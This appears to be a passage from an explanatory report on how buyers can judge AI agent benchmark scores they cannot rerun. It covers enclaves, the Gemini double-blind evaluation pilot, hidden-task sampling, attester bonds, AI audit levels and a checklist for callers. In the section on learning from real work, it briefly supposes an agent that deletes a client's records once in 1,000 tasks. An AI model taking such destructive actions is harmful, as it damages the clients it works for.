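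Enclaves used to be far too slow for this. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, which had no graphics chip, produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 per second at $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. Newer graphics chips have enclaves of their own, which removes most of the difference. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that a model with about 744 billion parameters took 6.7% longer in an enclave on eight such chips, and about 33% longer with tools attached for inspecting its internal workings. They work for Tinfoil, whose enclave service the test used.

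*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes a lighter arrangement that doesn't need an enclave. An observer program monitors a run on the researcher's own machine and signs hashes of the code, settings and output, along with the reported scores. The program never reads the data, so researchers can use it with a secret test, but its signature isn't evidence of which tasks the agent was given.

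### The pilot with Google's Gemini

Trask and colleagues tried the enclave procedure on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model whose weights Google keeps secret. The tester, the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used prompts from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had ever processed, on topics such as cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The enclave ran on an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip in Google's cloud, and PySyft, a program by the non-profit OpenMined, handled the uploads and approvals.

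The Singapore AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own unreleased prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In an earlier test in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only a public model and public data, so neither had anything secret to protect.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that the testers could not see the model's weights and that Google could not see the testers' prompts. The pilot is evidence that organisations will trust an enclave with real secrets, but it did not produce a result that a caller could use, because neither the announcement nor the paper gives a score. AVERI's staff decrypted the prompts and answers and marked the answers themselves, so the hardware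 attestation covers how the model produced its answers but not the marking.

Trask and colleagues admit that the pilot fell short of their own procedure. Google's software for running the model included proprietary code, and the team decided that replacing it with open-source parts would be too much work. AVERI knew this and approved a setup it could not fully inspect. The enclave's operating system has public source code, but outsiders cannot reproduce the individual builds because each requires a private signing key. The team also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the hardware attestation report.

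These gaps matter because an enclave is secure only if the company hosting it and the chip's maker do not collude against the user. In the pilot, the host was Google, which also owned the model and had the most reason to want the prompts. Of the paper's 30 authors, 15 listed Google as an affiliation. There is no sign that Google read the prompts, and the paper discloses the weaknesses. Still, an attester with a valuable test should ask for a host that does not own the model and for someone else to verify the report.

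Researchers have published physical attacks on enclaves, which chip makers do not design their products to withstand. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concludes that enclaves make attacks harder but are not secure enough against a hostile administrator who targets a particular user. It advises anyone with that concern to avoid shared machines run by providers they cannot trust. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test in enclaves from several makers. Readers can then rely on the result from whichever maker they trust, but the model and the tasks are exposed if any one enclave fails.

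Agents are harder to test this way than models that only answer prompts. If an agent searches the web, its queries can leak parts of the tasks outside the enclave. The attester would have to give it recorded pages instead, and both parties would have to review the code of every tool. Trask and colleagues already found that legal agreements and code review were a greater obstacle than the extra computing.

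### Cryptography without an enclave

Two parties can also run a private test without trusting a chip maker to keep their secrets. In secure multi-party computation, the model's owner and the test's owner each use their own computer and exchange messages that look random. Together the computers work out the score, and neither party learns anything about the other's data beyond what the score reveals.

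*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compares this method with two alternatives: an enclave, and a trusted third party that sees both the model and the test. The comparison used Llama 2 7B, a fairly small model, and a word-prediction test with 5,153 samples. The times are for samples of 100 tokens.

| Arrangement | Time per sample | Data sent for the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.053 seconds | 26 gigabytes |
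| Enclave | 0.054 seconds | 26 gigabytes |
| Multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | About 199,000 gigabytes |

At these speeds, the whole test takes under five minutes in an enclave and about 17.6 hours with multi-party computation, which also sends about 39 gigabytes per sample. An agent may write thousands of tokens for each task, so multi-party computation, like proofs of inference, is currently impractical for long runs. The most efficient systems assume that both parties follow the protocol. Others don't, but all of them require both parties to know the model's architecture.

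### Finding out whether the hidden test is any good

A caller who relies on a hidden test needs to know whether the stated computation took place, whether the tasks stayed secret and whether the test was any good. An enclave provides evidence that the computation took place. It can keep the tasks from the provider during the run, but it cannot rule out an earlier leak. It provides no evidence of the test's quality, because it will run a test full of wrong reference answers and sign the score. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) make the same point about weather data in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*: such a system can confirm that a report of rain came from a particular website, but not that it is raining.

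Somebody therefore has to read the tasks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends keeping the live tasks secret while publishing how the testing organisation works, including who governs it, how it produces tasks, chooses evaluators and tests for contamination, and when it retires tasks. This information helps readers decide whether the organisation is likely to write good tests, but it won't reveal a wrong answer.

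Outside experts could also inspect a sample of the tasks. Rajore and colleagues calculate that if at least 5% of the tasks are faulty, a random sample of 100 has at most a 0.6% chance of containing none. However, an attester that picks the sample can leave out tasks it knows to be bad, and if an auditor picks it instead, everyone else has to trust the auditor.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a method in which neither party chooses which tasks are opened. The attester hashes each task separately, with its own salt, and registers the list of hashes with several independent servers. Seconds later, a public network produces a random number that determines which tasks the attester must open. The servers sign receipts showing when the list was registered, so anyone can check that it came before the number.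 A task that the attester fails to open counts as faulty. Readers have to trust that at least one of the servers they require is honest, and that fewer of the network's operators collude than it would take to predict the number.

A dishonest attester could register the same tasks several times in different orders and show readers only the sample that looks best. The table shows the effect for a test of 1,000 tasks when the attester has to open 100 of them.

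| Faulty tasks among the 1,000 | Chance that one sample contains none | Chance that the best of five samples contains none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 88% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 2.2% |

To prevent this, readers agree in advance on a name for the test, and each server accepts only one list under that name. Karamuk and colleagues have so far tried the system only on local servers. The system also covers only the registered list, so an attester could register good tasks and test the agent on others. An enclave can prevent this substitution by checking the tasks it receives against the registered hashes.

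Epoch AI eventually corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, so a random sample of just ten would have included at least one of these more than 99% of the time. Experts would still have had to notice the fault, and readers apparently missed one for a while even in the few published problems. Experts are more likely to find such mistakes if they solve each sampled task themselves before seeing the official answer.

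## Deciding how much to trust a result nobody can repeat

Few attesters use enclaves or reveal a random sample of their tasks, so callers will often receive a signed score that they cannot repeat. Mittal's limitation covers all such scores and many others. Because it joins its two conditions with "or", either random outputs or a private test would be enough to bring back the whole trust problem. Each condition can be present or absent, which gives four cases, and a caller's position differs a good deal between them.

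### Who can check what

| | Public test | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Stable outputs | Any reader with the same setup can repeat the run token for token | Only the attester, and anyone it gives the tasks to, can repeat the run token for token |
| Variable outputs | Any reader can compare average scores | Only the attester, and anyone it gives the tasks to, can compare average scores |

If outputs are stable and the test is public, a reader can repeat the run and expose even one invented pass. The reader still has to ask whether the provider trained on the tasks and whether the test resembles the caller's own work. Few agents can be checked this way, since most rely on hosted models, which rarely offer exact repeats.

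If outputs vary but the test is public, a reader can expose a large lie with little effort, but not a small one. Smaller lies are also less tempting because they gain the seller less. In Mittal's example, selling a 55% agent as a 92% one gains 0.37, whereas selling a 90% agent as a 92% one would gain only 0.02. Readers therefore still have to rely on trust for differences of a point or two, which matter mainly between close rivals.

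If the test is still hidden when the attester signs the result, stable outputs don't help an outsider check it. Once the tasks are shared with a second examiner or released to readers, either could confirm the result with a single run, because the outputs are stable. A provider that runs its own model can also repeat the requests it received to catch an attester who altered the answers to lower the score, but it has no reason to report one who altered them to raise it.

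If an agent's outputs vary and the test is hidden, outsiders must take the word of whoever reported the result until they release the tasks or let someone else use them. Even then, the result can only be checked statistically, because the agent may answer differently each time.

"In full" fairly describes attestation only if the test is hidden and the attester has adopted none of the remedies for that. It doesn't describe screening in any of the four cases, because callers who can judge the answers can always set their own tasks. Mittal relies on this elsewhere in the paper, calling attestation "an optimization, not a foundation". A caller who trusts no attester goes back to testing agents and learning from their work, which is slower and costs more. A worthless attestation therefore does no harm to a caller who ignores it, although it can badly mislead one who believes it.

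### Passing by luck

Theorem 2 gives the credential a fixed cost for each type of provider. When outputs vary, however, a provider buys only a chance of passing. Suppose a test has 20 tasks and a pass mark of 16. The 92% agent passes 98.2% of the time and the 55% agent 1.9%. If there are equal numbers of good and weak providers and each may try once, about 98% of the agents that earn the credential are good, so randomness alone does little to make the credential less reliable.

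Unseen retries weaken the credential much more. The 55% agent passes at least once in 50 attempts 61% of the time. If every provider could make up to 50 attempts and show callers only a pass, about 62% of the agents with the credential would be good. The average reliability of all agents with the credential would be about 78%, compared with 91% when each provider has one attempt and 73.5% when there is no test.

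Each attempt gives the weak provider a 1.9% chance of gaining g, so it keeps trying as long as an attempt costs less than 0.019 times g. If an attempt costs $20, trying again is worthwhile whenever g is more than about $1,060. As with the earlier ten-task test, a higher fee would stop the weak provider without deterring the good one, but if the fee has to stay low, someone must count the attempts.

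It is difficult to limit or count a provider's attempts at a public test, because the provider can hire one attester after another and show callers only the first passing result. With a hidden test, every attempt goes through the attester that holds the test. That attester can limit the number of attempts or print the number on the certificate, provided that providers cannot return under new names.

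Hiding the test restrains the provider, but it also makes selective reporting by the attester harder to detect. Nobody counts the attester's runs, so it could run a client's agent 50 times and sign the best result. If the test were public, a reader could repeat the run and find that the agent with a 55% pass rate usually passes about 11 of the 20 tasks, but nobody outside can repeat a run on a hidden test.

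### Bonds and random checks

Mittal suggests that attesters post bonds, which go to a harmed caller if a rerun shows that the score was inflated. When outputs vary, an honest attester can lose its bond through bad luck. Suppose the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and an attester forfeits its bond if a rerun scores 2 or more points lower. An honest attester then loses its bond in 17% of audits. Cutting that to 1% requires a margin of 4.9 points, but an attester who inflates a score by that much is then caught only half the time. If the attester and the auditor each average five runs, the margin needed to reach 1% falls to 2.2 points.

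The bond also has to be large enough to make up for infrequent audits. If auditors rerun 2% of results and detect inflation half the time, an attester that signs an inflated result has a 1% chance of losing its bond, so the bond must be about 100 times the bribe. If each audit has a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest attester would lose its bond on one result in 5,000. The expected loss is small, but a small firm may not be able to set aside enough money for the bond.

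Callers who would receive the bond also have a reason to cheat. If a caller reran the test ten times and submitted only the lowest score, an honest attester would lose its bond about 7% of the time instead of 1%. The rules should therefore fix the number of reruns in advance and require an independent party to do them. If the test is hidden, that party also needs access to the tasks, so a bond works only if there is a second examiner.

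*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for organisations that run their own evaluations of AI systems. An independent evaluator reviews every submission and reruns 2% of them. The sample covers each organisation at least once per cycle and otherwise favours systems that score close to certain limits, such as the one for unsafe actions. A rerun result outside the reported confidence interval is flagged, and a governance body settles any dispute. Only the evaluator needs the tasks, so the scheme could also work for hidden tests.

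One check per cycle is a weak deterrent for an organisation that submits many results. If 5 of its 50 results are false and the evaluator reruns one at random, the organisation has a 90% chance of avoiding detection. Over ten such cycles, its chance of never being caught falls to 35%.

How often the scheme flags honest results depends on the agent. The interval is calculated by resampling the tasks, so it includes variation from the choice of tasks, even though the rerun uses the same ones. If an agent has a 70% chance of passing each task, an honest rerun falls outside a 95% interval about 17% of the time. If the outcome of most tasks is certain, as in the second case of the earlier dispute, the figure is about 2.5%. False alarms matter less here than with a bond because a flag leads only to an investigation. Raza and colleagues admit that rerunning a sample reduces the conflict of interest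 in self-evaluation but does not remove it, and they have not yet validated the framework in practice.

### Several attesters

Callers can also consult several attesters, as Mittal recommends. This reduces the effect of chance and of a single corrupt attester, but not of errors that the attesters share. Ten similar scores look more convincing than one, even when they all contain the same error. Suppose faulty tasks raise an agent's score by 5 points, and the chance variation in each attester's run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The typical error is then 5.2 points for one attester's score and 5.0 points for the average score from ten attesters who use the same test.

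Attesters can share errors even if they use different tests, for instance because the same model grades the answers. Mittal notes that agents with similar training data tend to fail on the same inputs, so a majority of them can be wrong together. Graders with similar training data tend to share errors too. Attesters who get most of their income from one provider also have a common reason to please it. The most useful second opinion comes from an attester with its own tasks, a different grader and another source of income.

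A provider who chooses the attesters can hire several and show callers only a pass. If the provider of the 55% agent hires ten attesters to run separate 20-task tests, it has a 17% chance of getting at least one pass. The caller should therefore choose the attesters or insist on a list of every attester the provider hired.

### Learning from the agent's real work

In the safeguard that Mittal considers decisive, callers compare an attester's predictions with how agents perform on real work, and give less weight to attesters whose predictions are regularly too high. No one has to repeat the test, so this works equally well whether the test is public or hidden.

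Nine tasks are usually enough to catch an agent that is advertised as succeeding on 92% of tasks but succeeds on only 55%. The caller gives the agent nine tasks whose answers the caller can check, and rejects the agent if it succeeds on six or fewer. This rule wrongly rejects a 92% agent 3% of the time and catches a 55% agent 85% of the time. Detecting a less overstated success rate takes many more tasks. Catching an 85% agent advertised as a 92% one takes about 114, if the caller accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detection.

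A caller may never have 114 checkable tasks for one agent, but it can combine results from all the agents that an attester has signed for. If the attester signs for a 92% success rate on each of 19 agents that really achieve 85%, six tasks from each agent provide about as much evidence against the attester as 114 tasks from one agent, though six tasks reveal very little about any single agent.

Detection also raises the cost of overclaiming. Mittal estimates a provider's loss of future earnings at roughly

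δpg / (1 − δ),

where p is the chance of being caught in each period and δ is how much the provider values the next period's earnings relative to this period's. The loss is greater than g if p is greater than (1 − δ)/δ. With δ at 0.9, the threshold is about 11%, and a nine-task check in every period catches the 55% agent far more often than that. A provider who cares about future business can thus have good reason to be honest even if every attestation is worthless.

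This protection is weakest against rare disasters. An agent that deletes a client's records once in 1,000 tasks on average has a 37% chance of completing its first 1,000 without doing so. A caller would need about 3,000 tasks without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. If a single disaster would ruin the caller, it can't rely on learning from one.

It also fails if nobody can check the answers. A wrong summary of an indemnification clause may go unnoticed until a dispute years later, so the provider has almost no chance of being caught in any one period.

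A provider who can come back under a new name loses little by being caught. Callers can protect themselves by treating every new name as unproven, but that makes it harder for honest newcomers to get work.

An agent's past results are a poor guide to its future performance if the provider has changed the model. Mittal would discard old evidence whenever the version changes, but callers can do this only if they know about the change. Otherwise, they have to repeat a few known tasks at intervals to check for changes.

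In discussing Theorem 2, Mittal says the lemons problem may be unsolvable where nobody can build a credible test or where identities don't last. Those conditions describe the limits of verification better than random outputs and private tests do, because the caller can often still check the agent's work when outputs vary and tests are private.

### Professions whose work outsiders cannot repeat

Investors have long relied on checks they cannot repeat. An outsider can't redo a company's financial audit because the records are confidential, so investors rely on the auditor's licence, its legal liability and rules about its independence. In the United States, auditors of listed companies must also keep their working papers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, inspects a selection of audits to see whether the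 auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion. An attester could similarly let an inspector examine its hidden tasks and transcripts.

Attesters are harder to hold to account than financial auditors in one respect. A company that invents its profits may eventually run out of cash, which exposes the bad audit. An inflated agent score may never come to light if nobody checks the agent's work.

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, found that in a certain class of markets, a certifier with a monopoly does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard. A plain "pass" on the 20-task test is this kind of certificate. An agent with an 85% success rate would pass 83% of the time, so a pass hardly helps a caller who needs to distinguish that agent from one with a 92% success rate. Callers should therefore ask for the score.

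Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they know. This is encouraging for callers if someone can detect false reports, but if no one can, competition may favour the attester most willing to please. Certification has limits even when it works as intended. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) found that a certifier gives sellers more reason to supply good quality, though not as much as fully informed buyers would.

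An attester paid by the provider has a reason to please it. Credit rating agencies face the same criticism because bond issuers usually pay them. Having callers pay the attester might reduce this problem, but in theoretical work, Stahl and Strausz (2017) identify two advantages of having the seller pay. First, a missing certificate suggests to buyers that the seller has low quality to hide. If buyers arrange the certification themselves, they learn nothing from its absence. Second, a certifier that sells to buyers has an incentive to keep the market opaque.

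Neither advantage helps if the certifier takes bribes. A reasonable compromise is for the provider to owe a fixed fee whatever the score, as in the specimen record. This removes the direct reward for a high score, although the certifier may still hope for repeat business.

### Audits of AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits for companies that develop the most capable models. The audits would cover a company's safety and security practices rather than one agent's score, but much of the evidence is confidential, so their readers are in a similar position to a caller with a hidden test. The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit justifies and what it could have missed. The costs and dates in the table are the proposal's estimates from January 2026, and it describes the costs as very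 uncertain.

| Level | Duration and access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of the model through its API and limited internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud and undisclosed systems | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
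| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the audited model is the one customers use. This can reveal careless work or selective reporting. The auditor has a good chance of detecting most deliberate concealment only at AAL-3, where someone other than the audited company must fund the audit. The levels that were feasible first therefore assume that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor, which a caller worried about overclaiming cannot assume. Many of the contributors work for organisations that test or audit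 AI systems and would benefit from more demand for audits, so their frankness about the limits of the lower levels is more credible.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and want the conclusion to lapse when they no longer hold. This matters because, as Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

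One commercial certification already includes regular retesting. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the American accountants' professional body and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company have jointly launched a certification covering the business risks of AI systems and agents. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, it combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Between tests, a caller still needs to know whether the agent has changed.

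Outside auditing will soon become more common. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. 林 (2026) points out in *川普與科技業簽AI安全自律協議，稽核責任如何落實？* that the accord also leaves open who chooses the auditor and whether the reports will be public, and that it sets no penalty for a breach.

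Desai, who runs the auditing firm Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires. Customers could also mistake a favourable report on a few safeguards for an endorsement of the whole system. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that the accord needs rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both work for firms that might gain from stricter rules, but Mittal's model also implies that honest attesters are at a disadvantage when customers cannot tell good work from bad. In any case, the accord's auditors will examine safety controls, so a caller will not learn from their reports how well an agent summarises contracts.

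### A procedure for the caller

A caller who has a signed score and cannot repeat the whole test can take the following steps:

1. Consider the worst failure first. If a single mistake could be ruinous, or nobody would notice it, don't rely on any score. Restrict what the agent can do, or have a person check each result.
2. Find out who can repeat the test. If it is public, look for an independent rerun or pay for one. On a test with several hundred tasks, one run will normally expose a lie of ten points.
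3. If the test is hidden, ask the attester who paid, how many attempts the agent had and when anyone else will see the tasks. Give the score substantial weight if an independent examiner has confirmed it, and some weight if the attester has committed to the tasks and to a release date. Otherwise, use it only to decide which agents to try.
4. Give the agent nine tasks that the provider has not seen and whose answers are known. If the claimed success rate is about 92%, reject the agent if it succeeds on six or fewer. An 85% agent will still pass this check 86% of the time.
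5. Start with work that is easy to check and cheap to redo. Record the results by agent and by attester, and give the agent more important work only as good results accumulate.
6. Go back to step 4 whenever the provider changes the model or the scaffold, and repeat it from time to time with fresh tasks in case of an unannounced change.
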